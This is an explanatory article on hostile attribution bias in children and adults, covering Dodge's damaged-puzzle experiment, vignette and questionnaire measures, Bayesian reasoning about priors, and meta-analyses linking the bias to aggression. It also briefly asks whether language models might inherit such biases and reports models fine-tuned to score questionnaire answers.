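# Hostile attribution bias and over-detection of agency in humans, and whether AI systems inherit them

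## Inferring intent: the basic ideas

Hostile attribution bias is the tendency to judge that harm was intended when the evidence leaves intent unclear. The term dates from 1980, and most of the research on it concerns how aggressive children explain minor injuries and slights from other children. Two related ideas from elsewhere in psychology are that people at first take any action to be deliberate, and that they see agents (beings with goals) where there are none.

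In the Duke Center for Child and Family Policy's *Home Interview With Child* (2022), the interviewer tells a child to imagine walking to school in brand new sneakers. A kid named John bumps into the child from behind, and the child stumbles into a mud puddle and gets the sneakers muddy. The interviewer then asks why John did it and what the child would do about him. Psychologists call such an event an ambiguous provocation because it harms someone and could equally have been accidental or deliberate. They call a short written, spoken or filmed story of this kind a vignette.

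Hostile attribution bias concerns judgments of hostile intent, such as a child's answer that John wanted to ruin the shoes. Saying only that John did it on purpose is a weaker claim, because he might have shoved the child out of the path of a bicycle or meant the shove as a rough hello. Rosset, in *It's no accident*, proposed that people have an intentionality bias, meaning that they judge every action intentional by default. *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* illustrates this with the sentence "She broke the vase". On this account, people first assume she broke it deliberately and conclude that it was an accident only by overriding that judgment.

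The claim that somebody caused the stumble is smaller still. Suppose the child feels a jolt, lands in the puddle and turns round to an empty street. Deciding whether a person or a gust of wind caused the jolt involves agency detection, which means judging that a being with goals caused something, or that something is such a being.

These claims are nested, because a hostile act must be intended and an intended act needs an agent. Nobody can therefore consistently think hostility more likely than intent, or intent more likely than an agent. But evidence for a bias in one of these judgments doesn't necessarily show a bias in the others. People who see agents everywhere might think most of them are friendly. People can also sense that an event had a purpose without believing that anyone intended it. In the experiments in *Means to an end*, participants reliably distinguished accidental from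 intentional acts, even where a preference for purpose-based explanations may have influenced some of their moral judgments.

Researchers do not always separate the claim that an act was intentional from the claim that it was hostile. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, assistants coded a child's explanation as hostile if the child indicated that the other person had caused the harm on purpose, although the interviewer asked separately whether the other person was trying to be mean. Inferring hostility from intent is a short step in the muddy shoes example, but the bicycle example shows that it is still a separate inference.

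### From the bump to the response

Crick and Dodge's *A review and reformulation of social information-processing mechanisms in children's social adjustment* (1994) is the standard source for the social information processing model, which describes six mental steps between a social event and a person's response. Kenneth Dodge's 1980 experiment with damaged puzzles started much of this research. Suppose a boy named Sam has just landed in the puddle.

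When John bumps into another boy, the boy first encodes cues such as how hard the bump was, whether anyone laughed, and what John's face looked like. There are too many cues to take in, so he attends to only some of them. *Children's Defensive Mindset* (Dodge, 2024) describes an experiment by Gouze in which 4- and 5-year-old boys watched puppets either fighting or sharing, and pressed a button whenever a red light came on in the corner of the screen. The boys whose reactions slowed most during the fights were also more physically aggressive on the playground.

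Next Sam interprets the cues, deciding either that John tripped or that John was out to get him. Hostile attribution happens at this step. Real motives are more varied than these two. Johansson, Rötkönen and Jern (2020), in *Is the association between childhood maltreatment and aggressive behavior mediated by hostile attribution bias...?*, used a questionnaire for adults in which someone bumps the respondent's arm and spills their coffee. Respondents rate how likely each of four explanations is: the person wanted to burn them, wanted to embarrass them in front of a customer, was thinking about the meeting, or had an accident.

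Then Sam needs a goal, such as getting even, staying on good terms with John, or reaching school on time. In his later account, Dodge includes emotion in this step because he thinks anger or fear energizes the goal. He reports that when children watched filmed provocations, the heart rates of aggressive children, especially boys, rose more than those of other children and took longer to settle.

Once he has a goal, Sam recalls possible responses (shove John back, ask him why, tell a teacher, walk on) and evaluates them. Fontaine and Dodge expressed this fifth step, evaluation, as arithmetic. They multiply how strongly the child expects each outcome of a response by how much he values it, then add the results. With invented numbers, Sam might think a shove is 90% likely to make John leave him alone, which he values at 5, and 50% likely to get him punished by a teacher, which he values at −6.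 The shove scores 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. For a boy who minds punishment less and values it at −2, the shove scores 3.5. The child goes ahead if the score clears a minimum level of acceptability and otherwise looks for another response. Dodge does not insist that children actually do this calculation, even unconsciously.

Finally, Sam acts, which also takes skill. Interviewers asked children to act out a firm but peaceful reply to a provocation, such as asking for a toy back, and rated the aggressive children as less competent at it.

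A hostile reading at the second step does not determine what happens at the sixth. Dodge cites work in which depressed children read hostility into provocations much as aggressive children do, but judged hitting back to be a bad response that they could not easily carry out. They favoured withdrawal, such as hiding or crying.

Aggression does not always need a hostile reading either, so psychologists distinguish two forms of it. Reactive aggression is an angry response to a perceived threat or provocation, as when Sam shoves John back. Proactive aggression is planned and used to gain something. A child who pushes a smaller one off a swing to get the swing need not think that anybody wronged him. Crick and Dodge's *Social information-processing mechanisms in reactive and proactive aggression* (1996) tested this distinction in 624 children aged 9 to 12. It predicted that only reactively aggressive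 children would over-attribute hostile intent, an error at the second step, and that only proactively aggressive children would view aggression and its results favourably, which belongs to the fifth step. The data supported both predictions at least in part.

The orderly sequence is also an idealisation. Verhoef, van Dijk and de Castro (2022) argue in *A Dual-Mode Social-Information-Processing Model to Explain Individual Differences in Children's Aggressive Behavior* that a very aroused child can react to a cue by hitting someone, without first judging intent. Part of their evidence is a problem-solving task in which aggressive children rejected by their peers came up with more hostile solutions than other children when they had to answer at once. The difference disappeared when they had to wait 20 seconds and think of alternatives. If this is right, children in interviews sometimes give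 explanations that they would never have formed on the playground.

### When a hostile reading is a bias

So far, "bias" has meant only a tendency to give hostile answers, whether or not they are mistaken. We can use a little probability theory to define precisely when they are mistaken.

Suppose that a peer who is hostile causes Sam this sort of harm with probability 0.8 in a given encounter, and a peer who is not hostile does so, by accident, with probability 0.2. The numbers are made up. What Sam should conclude from a bump also depends on his prior, which is how probable he takes hostility to be before seeing the evidence at hand. Give Sam a prior of 0.4, and give his classmate Mia, who lands in the same puddle, a prior of 0.1. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a hostile bump by the probability of any bump at all:

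Mia: (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

Sam: (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 73%

Mia's figure is easier to see by counting 100 encounters. Ten are with hostile children and produce 8 bumps, and 90 are with harmless children and produce 18. So 8 of the 26 bumps come from hostile children.

Mia thinks John probably had an accident and Sam thinks he probably did it on purpose, though they felt the same bump and reasoned in the same way. Sam is biased only if his starting estimate of 0.4 is wrong for the children around him. If four in ten of the children he meets at school really are out to hurt him, 73% is the correct answer, and Mia would be too trusting there. If the figure is one in ten, his 73% is more than double what it should be.

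Verhoef and colleagues write that children who have been repeatedly victimised may go on expecting to be victimised in later settings that are not hostile. *Working memory guidance of visual attention to threat in offenders* describes the same process in adults. A person who has often seen heated arguments end in fights adjusts their beliefs, then interprets new arguments according to those beliefs. In both cases, the expectation was reasonable in the setting where the person learned it.

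A high prior alone should give way to experience. By the numbers above, a single uneventful encounter with John should lower Sam's suspicion of him from 40% to about 14%, because hostile children rarely let an opportunity pass. Some people seem to learn less than this from others' conduct. *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent* fitted a Bayesian model to behaviour in a game about dividing money. People with more paranoid beliefs attributed more harmful intent in any new interaction, which looks like Sam's prior, but their behaviour also depended less on what they had inferred from earlier encounters. This weaker influence of past encounters is harder to justify than a high prior as a sensible response to a rough neighbourhood.

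Even with the right prior, Mia could underestimate how often people bump into each other by accident. If she puts the probability at 0.05 instead of 0.2, her belief in hostility rises from 31% to 64%. Missing a cue matters as much. Suppose John apologises at once, and apologies are six times as likely after an accident as after an attack. Hearing the apology should lower Sam's belief in hostility from 73% to 31%. If he is too busy looking for people laughing to hear it, his belief stays at 73%, and the error is in the first of the six steps.

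This makes hostile attribution bias hard to establish from vignettes. Johansson and colleagues describe the bias as mistakenly reading social cues as hostile. But because John is fictional, there is no fact about what he meant, so no single answer to the puddle story can be a mistake. A high rate of hostile answers shows that a child expects hostility. To call that expectation a bias, researchers also need to know something about the child's surroundings, or to test the child on events where someone knows the true intent.

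### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

When the true intent is known, calling a hostile act hostile is a hit, and calling it an accident is a miss. Calling an act hostile when it was not is a false alarm, and so is concluding that an agent is present when there is none.

Beliefs come in degrees, but Sam either shoves John or he doesn't, so he needs a decision threshold, which is how sure he must be before he treats the bump as an attack. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 50%, and Mia, at 31%, should ignore the bump. If a miss is four times as bad, because real attackers come back, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Now Mia should treat the bump as hostile even though she thinks it was probably an accident. Over her 26 bumps, this policy produces 8 hits and 18 false alarms. Counting each false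 alarm as one unit of harm, that is 18 units, whereas ignoring all 26 bumps would produce 8 × 4 = 32. Mia's reasoning is therefore sound even though most of her alarms are false. The theory that humans over-detect agents starts from the same reasoning, with predators in place of schoolmates.

A lower threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms, and the extra hits are easy to mistake for skill. Dodge reports that aggressive children identified hostile intent in filmed provocations more accurately than other children did, and kind intent less accurately. He takes this to mean that they are good at detecting hostility, but the same pattern would appear if they simply said "hostile" more often. A child who said it every time would score perfectly on the hostile films and get every kind one wrong. The test was also small, with two films each of hostile, kind and accidental acts. Van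 Dijk, Orobio de Castro and colleagues (2018), in *Was it meant to be mean?*, treat the assumption that others are hostile and the ability to infer their intentions correctly as separate variables.

Most studies in this field compare groups, and they often report the difference as an effect size, d, which is the gap between two group averages measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how much individuals vary). For example, the Fast Track Project's *Home Interview with Child*, from a large trial of a programme for aggressive children, has eight stories, so a child can give between zero and eight hostile explanations. If aggressive children averaged 3.0 and other children 2.2, with a standard deviation of 2, d would be 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a d of 0.4, the two groups' scores overlap a great deal. If the scores follow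 a bell curve, a randomly chosen aggressive child would score higher than a randomly chosen child from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. An effect of that size can therefore be nearly useless for judging a particular child, even if it matters across a population.

### The question for language models

A language model gets its abilities in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict human text. Given the start of a passage, it produces a probability for each possible next piece, and training adjusts the model to make the real continuation more probable. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers and on rewards for answers they prefer, so that it follows instructions and behaves as they want.

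Human text is full of judgments about intent. Novelists explain what their characters meant, courts rule on whether a defendant acted deliberately, and people complain online that a colleague left them off an email on purpose. A language model that predicts such passages well has to learn something about when people write "on purpose" and when they write "by accident". It might therefore learn the habits of judgment described above, including the mistaken ones.

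A model might also go wrong even when no individual writer did. People rarely write about an accidental bump on the way to school, but a deliberate one makes a story, so deliberate harm may well be more common in writing than in ordinary life. A model that took its prior from that writing would then expect too much hostility. Post-training could reduce that expectation or make the model too charitable, and reasoning alone cannot settle which. The distinction between Sam and Mia applies here too. If a model reads a missing file as sabotage, that reading is biased only if the model overestimates how common sabotage is where it is working.

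## The damaged-puzzle experiment and how hostile attribution is measured

The damaged-puzzle experiment comes from Dodge's *Social cognition and children's aggressive behavior* (1980). Dodge tested whether aggressive boys and other boys would respond differently to the same damage, and whether this depended on what they knew about the intent of the child who caused it. The boys were 7 to 12 years old, and half were chronically aggressive, according to their teachers and classmates.

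Each boy came to the laboratory alone and worked on a puzzle, competing for a prize against an unknown boy next door. Halfway through, he took a break in a lounge, where he heard over an intercom what he took to be the other boy entering the room with his puzzle and remarking on how much of it was done, and then a crash. Dodge had randomly assigned each participant to hear one of three recordings. In the hostile version, the other boy said before the crash that he didn't want the participant to win and would mess the puzzle up. In the benign version, he offered to help by adding some pieces, and after the crash he said he hadn't meant to drop the puzzle. In the ambiguous version, he made only the opening remark.

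All the boys lost their puzzles and their chance of the prize, so only the apparent intent differed. The experimenter then showed each boy a partly finished puzzle in another room, told him that it was the other boy's, left him alone with it and secretly filmed what he did. In his 2024 account, Dodge gives the share of boys who retaliated aggressively:

| The other boy's intent | Aggressive boys | Non-aggressive boys |
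|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 47% | 40% |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 7% |
| Benign | 0% | 0% |

Dodge interpreted the results as showing that the groups differed only when the intent was unclear. The two clear conditions were meant to rule out simpler explanations. If aggressive boys retaliated more often whatever the cause, they should also have retaliated much more than the others in the hostile condition. If they could not understand a kind intention, some of them should have retaliated in the benign condition, and none did.

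The camera recorded only what the boys did, so Dodge had to infer what they thought. He writes that under ambiguity the aggressive boys responded as if the peer had been hostile. That is a bit strong, since their 20% rate of retaliation in the ambiguous condition was less than half their 47% rate in the hostile condition. If boys who thought the damage was deliberate retaliated at the rate their group showed in the hostile condition, and boys who thought it was an accident never retaliated, then fewer than half of the aggressive boys (20/47, or about 43%) and about 17% of the others (7/40) took the ambiguous damage to be hostile.

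These percentages probably come from small groups of boys. Groups of 15 would produce exactly the figures in the table, and would mean that three aggressive boys and one non-aggressive boy retaliated in the ambiguous condition. A gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 60% of the time even if the groups did not differ. This count alone is therefore weak evidence, and the finding's credibility depends on the many later studies that looked for the same pattern.

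Dodge also asked boys to imagine provocations, such as a peer spilling milk on their lap, and to say why the peer did it and what they would do in response. The aggressive boys gave hostile explanations 25% of the time and the others 17%. Across both groups, boys said they would retaliate 60% of the time after a hostile explanation and 26% of the time after a benign one. If those two rates held in both groups, the extra hostile explanations would raise the aggressive boys' rate of threatened retaliation by less than 3 percentage points (8% of the 34-point gap). In that case, most of these boys' aggression must have had other causes.

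In the same year, Nasby, Hayden and DePaulo named the bias in a paper on aggressive boys who interpreted *unambiguous* social stimuli as displays of hostility. A boy who sees hostility in a plainly friendly gesture has made a mistake, so they were describing false alarms, while Dodge's ambiguous condition measured only an expectation of hostility. Dodge's aggressive boys made no visible false alarms in the benign condition, where the other boy had explained himself aloud. Later researchers mostly followed Dodge and used ambiguous events.

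### Asking children about a provocation

Few researchers stage a crash. Most tell a story, and van Dijk and colleagues used a typical one with Dutch children aged 3 to 7. The experimenter shows a boy some drawings and tells him that he is building a tower of blocks. Another boy in the room also has a block. The other boy puts his block on the tower, and the tower collapses. (Girls hear about another girl.)

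The experimenter first asks what happened, to check that the child has followed the story, and then asks the main question, "Was the boy being mean or not being mean?" A child who answers "mean" has to choose between "just a little mean" and "very mean". "Not mean" scores 0, "just a little mean" 1 and "very mean" 2. The child's hostile attribution score is the average over four stories.

Van Dijk and colleagues had two sets of four stories, with the same questions in both. Internal consistency, meaning how well a child's answers to the different stories go together, has a maximum of 1. It was 0.85 for the set with the block tower and the lemonade, and 0.66 for the set with a sand castle and a pot of paint instead. Changing the objects in the stories was enough to make the test noticeably less reliable.

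The wording of the question probably matters more. The average score was 1.21, and since no answer scores above 2, at least 60% of the answers must have been "mean". These were ordinary children hearing about events with no stated intent. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, interviewers told similar stories to Dutch children aged 4 to 9 but first asked why the other child had done it. They offered a choice (did the girl try to ruin your drawing, or did she not pay attention?) only when the first answer fitted neither reading, which happened 37% of the time. Coders counted 15% of the explanations as hostile. The children and some of the stories differed, so the gap is not a precise measure of the effect of wording, but it is hard to believe that the second group was just more trusting when the difference is fourfold. Many children who would not have mentioned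 meanness themselves will apparently agree to it when an adult suggests it. Van Dijk and colleagues varied which option came first, which deals with children who repeat the last thing they heard, but the children were offered the word "mean" in either order.

Interviewers can also ask about hostile and benign explanations separately. In the Fast Track Project's *What Do You Think* (2021), each of six stories comes with one question about a hostile reason and another about a benign one, so a child can find both plausible. Three stories involve other children and three involve an adult in authority. A test with only peers would miss a child who distrusts teachers but gets on well with classmates.

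### Stories, films, staged games and virtual reality

Stories cost little to use, and researchers can give them to the same children year after year. Dodge, Laird and colleagues (2002) did this with 387 children from kindergarten to third grade in *Multidimensional latent-construct analysis of children's social information processing patterns*. But the interviewer supplies the relevant details, so the child does not have to notice the other boy's face or decide which details matter.

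In 1987, Dodge and Coie showed boys films of one boy provoking another and asked them to imagine being the one in a numbered T-shirt. Boys whose teachers rated them as reactively aggressive were about twice as likely as the rest to call an ambiguous act hostile. However, a child watching a film knows that nobody has done anything to him.

Van Dijk and colleagues staged a sticker game for 85 children, in which puppets operated by the experimenter chose stickers for them. Some stickers were colourful and others were grey and badly drawn. In the ambiguous round, the puppet chose from two stickers that the child could not see and handed over a grey one. The two stickers could both have been grey, so the puppet might have had no choice. Even so, 60 of the 85 children called the puppet mean, 13 of them "very mean". Children who gave meaner ratings were more likely to pick a grey sticker for the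 puppet in return, although the experimenter had told them that puppets dislike those. A second measure of aggression in the same round, modelled on experiments in which people decide how much hot sauce someone must eat, was not significantly linked to the ratings.

To stage a provocation, the experimenter has to mislead children and upset them slightly, and then make amends (the nastiest puppet apologised and gave away three good stickers). It is also hard to provoke the same child many times without raising suspicion, so a staged score may depend on a single answer. Virtual reality is a possible compromise, because a programmed character can provoke every child identically and the child can act instead of predicting what he would do. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) lists virtual reality alongside stories, audio and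 film as a way of presenting realistic situations, and cites a 2023 test of boys' responses to conflict in a virtual setting. The choice of format also affects how strong the link between hostile attribution and aggression appears to be.

### Questionnaires for adults

Adults can read and rate stories themselves. The most widely used instrument is the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire, which Combs and colleagues introduced in 2007 for research on paranoia. Five of its 15 short stories describe deliberate acts, five describe accidents and five leave the intent open. In one of them, the respondent walks past a group of teenagers and hears them laugh.

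After each story, respondents rate how angry they would feel and how much they blame the other person, both on five-point scales, and how intentional the act was on a six-point scale. They also write down why the person did it and what they themselves would do. Trained raters score both written answers from 1 to 5. On the scale for the person's motive, an accident scores 1, an act that was somewhat deliberate but not meant to harm scores about 3, and a deliberate attempt to harm scores 5. This separates intent from hostility more carefully than asking whether the act was deliberate, yes or no. On the scale for the respondent's reaction, doing nothing scores 1, asking the person why scores 2, telling them not to do it again scores 3, yelling scores 4 and physical retaliation scores 5.

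The accident stories are useful because they have right answers. In data that Lyu and colleagues reanalysed, human raters scored the hostility of explanations given by 43 people with traumatic brain injuries and 43 healthy adults. On the ambiguous stories, the people with brain injuries averaged 1.97 and the healthy adults 1.69. The groups also differed on the accidents, with averages of 1.29 and 1.11, but did not differ reliably on the deliberate acts. So the people with brain injuries read some hostility into events written as accidents, which is closer to the error that Nasby and colleagues described than to Dodge's pattern.

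Two other instruments avoid written answers. Coccaro and colleagues validated the Social Information Processing-Attribution and Emotional Response Questionnaire in 2009 with healthy adults and impulsively aggressive patients. Respondents rate how far they agree with ready-made hostile and benign explanations, as in the spilled-coffee questions described earlier. In the Word Sentence Association Paradigm for Hostility, which is even shorter, respondents see an ambiguous sentence paired with a single word and rate how closely the two are related. A sentence about someone standing in the way, for instance, might be paired with "rude" on one occasion and "unaware" on another. Both instruments are quick to score, but like the "mean or not mean" question, they suggest a hostile reading to people who might not have thought of it.

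Written answers avoid this but are slow to score. Two trained raters had scored the brain injury data. Their agreement on individual answers, measured by an intraclass correlation (1 would be perfect agreement), was 0.80 for hostility and 0.73 for aggression. Lyu and colleagues tested whether language models could do the scoring instead. They took two fairly old models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google's Flan-T5-Large, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on the scored answers of 84 participants, half of them with brain injuries. The models then scored the answers of the other 86.

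The researchers compared each participant's average score from a model with the average from the human raters, using the ordinary correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated:

| | Hostility | Aggression |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater with the other | about 0.87 | about 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, not fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.89 |
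| Flan-T5-Large, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Flan-T5-Large, not fine-tuned | 0.48 | 0.83 |

The fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to beat the humans in a comparison that favours the models. The models are compared with the average of two raters, which is less noisy than either rater alone. A third human as good as the first two should correlate with that average at about 0.90 for hostility and 0.95 for aggression. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo is still slightly above those figures, and Flan-T5-Large is slightly below them. Both models were also trained on scores from the same two raters who marked the test.

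Answers from about 145 undergraduates, scored by different people, made a harder test. On the ambiguous stories the human raters agreed with each other at 0.87 for hostility, and the two fine-tuned models agreed with them at 0.75 and 0.70. For aggression on those stories the humans managed 0.78 and the models only 0.54 and 0.48. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the answers to these stories were simply harder to interpret, because the humans agreed less too. That explains some of the drop, but the models lost far more than the humans did. A research group with new participants should still have people score a sample by hand, especially of the ambiguous stories, which are the ones that measure the bias. (Using a model to score what people write is a different matter from giving the model the stories and asking what *it* concludes.)

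### Do the answers measure a bias?

Most of these tests rely on people's predictions of their own behaviour. In Dodge's data, boys predicted more retaliation than boys in the experiment carried out, although respondents might be expected to hide their aggression to make a good impression. After a hostile explanation, boys said they would retaliate 60% of the time, but only 40% to 47% of boys who heard a peer wreck their puzzle on purpose retaliated. After a benign explanation, they predicted retaliation 26% of the time, and no boy whose puzzle fell by accident retaliated. The situations were not the same, and a laboratory may make boys cautious. But some boys may want to sound tough, and an interviewer cannot tell from the answers alone whether a given child is overstating or understating his aggression.

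A boy's first answer may also influence his second. Having just said that the milk was spilled on purpose, he may feel that he ought to do something about it, in which case his second answer partly reflects a wish to be consistent. Observing behaviour separately avoids this problem. Dodge and Coie filmed boys playing together for 45 minutes on each of five days and interviewed them between sessions. Hostile attribution correlated at 0.20 with how often a boy overreacted aggressively, which accounts for 4% of the variation between boys. Its correlation with how often he used aggression to get something was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

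A four-year-old may call the other boy mean because he cannot yet separate what people intend from what happens, not because he suspects the boy of meaning harm. In that case, he lacks a skill, and teaching him to expect better of others wouldn't address that.

Van Dijk and colleagues tested this in 151 children with the stories and in the 85 who played the sticker game. Besides the ambiguous events, every child judged four events in which the intent was clear, one for each combination of good or bad intent and good or bad outcome. In one story, the boy likes you and wants to help, but knocks the tower down. In the game, a puppet with good intentions chose the colourful sticker, found that it was torn, and had to hand over the grey one. The researchers could then calculate how much each child's ratings depended on intent and how much on outcome. They also gave the children standard tests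 of false-belief understanding, such as asking what a teacher will think is in a pencil box that is full of balloons if the teacher has never looked inside.

Children who passed the false-belief tests gave more weight to intent, though age explained part of this in the first study and all of it in the second. Children who gave more hostile answers to the ambiguous events were swayed more by the outcome (correlations of 0.25 with the stories and 0.30 with the game), but they were not reliably worse at using intent (−0.15 and 0.08). Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that these children can use intent but are unusually sensitive to bad outcomes.

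The evidence that the children did not lack the skill is fairly good, but it covers only a simple version of it. The experimenter stated each intention outright in the stories and repeated it three times, so a child who cannot tell a smirk from an embarrassed smile would still have passed, and might misread real classmates for that reason. The children were also a typical sample, so the result may not hold for children with serious behaviour problems.

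The finding about outcomes has another possible explanation, because the same question is used to measure both hostile attribution and sensitivity to outcomes. A child who says "mean" because he is upset about his tower, without thinking about what the other boy wanted, would get a high hostile attribution score and also appear sensitive to outcomes. An open "why" question might separate children who are only upset from those who infer hostile intent, since a child who is only upset has no hostile motive to report.

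## How strongly hostile attribution is linked to aggression

Dodge's 1980 experiment was too small to show how strongly hostile attribution is linked to aggression, but researchers have since measured the link in tens of thousands of children. Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, cover most of this work. Both found that the link is fairly weak on average and varies a great deal between studies.

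Orobio de Castro, Veerman and colleagues (2002), in *Hostile Attribution of Intent and Aggressive Behavior*, pooled 41 studies with 6,017 participants and found a d of 0.35. Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues (2019), in *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited*, extended the search to 2017 and included 111 studies with 29,272 participants. Some studies reported several results, and the average across all 219 effect sizes was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39). The second meta-analysis includes nearly all of the studies in the first, so it is not an independent check. But about three quarters of its effect sizes are new, and adding them barely changed the estimate.

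Suppose a school has 100 aggressive children and 100 others, and their hostile attribution scores follow bell curves with a d of 0.35. About 64 of the aggressive children would score above the others' average, compared with 50 if there were no link. The two curves would overlap by 86%. A teacher who used the scores to guess which children were aggressive would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference is clearer among the highest scores. About seven of the 200 children would score more than two standard deviations above the others' average, and about five of those seven would be aggressive.

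The effects also vary widely around the average. Of the 219 effect sizes, 186 were in the predicted direction. Chance differences in who took part explain only 24% of the variation, while differences between studies explain 69%. The published standard error implies, very roughly, that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.25 between studies, which would put the true effect in most studies between −0.2 and 0.8.

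Journals may prefer positive results, which would make the average too high. The 2002 meta-analysis calculated that 3,411 unseen studies with no effect would be needed to cancel its result. Verhoef and colleagues considered that method weak and collected unpublished data instead, which supplied 66 of their effect sizes. These averaged 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the published ones. This is some evidence against such a bias, although researchers who found nothing may have been less likely to send in their data. There were also fewer small studies with negative results than expected. Verhoef and colleagues think this is because small studies often use clinical samples, where the link is stronger. The larger studies cluster around the overall average, so missing studies are unlikely to explain the whole link.

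### Where the link is stronger

The link was weakest in ordinary samples of children (d = 0.27), stronger where researchers had selected unusually aggressive children (0.39) and strongest in children referred to clinics (0.48). This doesn't necessarily mean that hostile attribution matters more in severe cases, because comparing extreme groups makes d larger even when the underlying relationship is the same. For example, a d of 0.27 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.13. With that same correlation, comparing children 1.5 standard deviations above the average for aggression with children 1.5 below it would produce a d of about 0.4.

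Rejection by peers made a larger difference. The average d was 0.61 in samples of children who were both aggressive and rejected, against 0.30 in samples chosen or measured on aggression alone. The gap was just as wide among studies that selected unusually aggressive children (0.62 against 0.31), so the use of extreme groups doesn't explain it. Verhoef and colleagues suggest that the link is stronger in rejected children because the stories, which are all about peers, match their memories of being rejected.

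A simpler explanation is that rejection might account for much of the 0.61, since rejected aggressive children differ from the comparison children in being rejected as well as aggressive. The meta-analysis cannot test this because it left out studies that selected children for rejection alone. Rejected children probably also face more real hostility than other children, in which case some of their suspicion is accurate.

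Emotional engagement matters more for interpreting the whole literature. According to the theory, an angry or frightened child is less able to reflect, so he falls back on what earlier encounters taught him to expect. Almost 98% of the effect sizes come from imagined events, such as a story about spilled milk, which make few children angry. If the theory is right, 0.33 could greatly understate the link on a real playground.

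To test this, Verhoef and colleagues compared studies by how they presented the provocation:

| How the child met the provocation | d | Studies | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a story | 0.44 | 17 | 30 |
| Heard a story | 0.36 | 42 | 82 |
| Heard a story with pictures | 0.27 | 14 | 32 |
| Watched it acted out with dolls | 0.27 | 1 | 3 |
| Saw pictures | 0.25 | 6 | 7 |
| Watched a film | 0.23 | 19 | 35 |
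| Played a computer game against a supposed peer | 0.36 | 1 | 2 |
| Dealt with a real peer | 1.33 | 2 | 3 |

They conclude that the link grows with emotional involvement. The d of 1.33 is very large for this field and differs significantly from every other row, but it comes from only 57 children. In a study of about 28 children, d must be nearly 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the small live studies that get noticed tend to be those with large effects.

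The rest of the table doesn't support the theory. Films are more vivid than print, yet the link was significantly weaker with films than with stories that children read for themselves. The children in the computer game believed they were playing against someone, yet d was only 0.36. Verhoef and colleagues reply that the game was a car race, in which getting in a rival's way may have seemed legitimate. That is possible, but it leaves only three effect sizes as evidence for the theory. Verhoef and colleagues recommend giving the same children both stories and live provocations, which would be a much better test than comparing different studies.

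Unreliable tests are another reason to think that 0.33 is too low. Random error in a score weakens its correlation with everything else, and the expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability. Studies reported the internal consistency of the hostile attribution measure for only 97 of the 219 effect sizes. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.94, with an average of 0.73, and more reliable measures went with larger effects. If 0.73 is typical, correcting for it raises the average d from 0.33 to about 0.39. A true d of 0.39 would appear as about 0.23 with the least reliable of these measures and 0.38 with the most reliable. Poor measurement therefore explains some of the variation between studies, but not a range from −0.2 to 0.8. (Measures of aggression contain error too, so the full correction would be somewhat larger.)

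It is also hard to tell which of these differences between studies matter, because they tend to occur together. For example, no study had put children from a clinic through a live provocation with a real peer. Verhoef and colleagues tried to estimate the influences of these differences jointly, but only 74 effect sizes had all the necessary information, and the analysis could not separate one influence from another.

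### Reactive and proactive aggression

The social information processing model predicts that hostile attribution is linked to reactive aggression, because a child who thinks someone hurt him on purpose gets angry and hits back. The model also predicts no link to proactive aggression, which doesn't require a grievance.

The classic evidence for this comes from Dodge and Coie's 1987 research and from *Social information-processing mechanisms in reactive and proactive aggression*. Dodge and Coie found correlations with filmed behaviour of 0.20 for angry overreaction and 0.05 for aggression used to get something, which fit the prediction. But it would take several hundred boys to show reliably that two such correlations differ.

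Verhoef and colleagues expected their meta-analysis to show that hostile attribution is linked more strongly to reactive aggression than to aggression in general, but it did not. The average d was 0.36 for reactive aggression and 0.33 for aggression in general, a difference that chance could easily produce. In ordinary samples the link was stronger for reactive aggression (0.40 against 0.26), but in samples selected for unusual aggression it was weaker (0.27 against 0.41).

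This result is weak evidence against the theory, because the test could hardly have detected the predicted difference between reactive and proactive aggression. Where a study had measured the two separately, Verhoef and colleagues used only the reactive results, because the theory predicted no link with proactive aggression. They then compared those results with results from studies that had not separated the two, in which the aggression measured was also largely reactive.

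The observed average effects, d = 0.36 for reactively aggressive children and 0.33 for general samples of aggressive children, are compatible with hostile attribution being linked only to reactive aggression or equally to reactive and proactive aggression. Suppose d is 0.36 for reactively aggressive children and zero for purely proactive ones. If four in five children in a general sample are reactively aggressive, the average for that sample should be about 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.29. The 26 reactive effect sizes vary too much to distinguish 0.29 from 0.36. If both kinds of aggression have the same link, the two averages should be equal.

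The assumption that most aggressive children are reactive is reasonable, and Verhoef and colleagues make the same point. They cite Dodge, Lochman and colleagues (1997), who in *Reactive and proactive aggression in school children* sorted 585 children into groups, including one for children who showed both kinds of aggression. These children make the theory harder to test because they will seem to show a link between hostile attribution and proactive aggression even if only their reactive aggression depends on it. A better test would pool the proactive results that the meta-analysis set aside and compare them with the reactive results from the same children.

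The specific link to reactive aggression is plausible but not yet proven. *Modification of hostile attribution bias reduces self-reported reactive aggressive behaviour in adolescents* provides some support from an experiment in which training that changed adolescents' attributions also lowered their self-reported reactive, but not proactive, aggression.

### Adults

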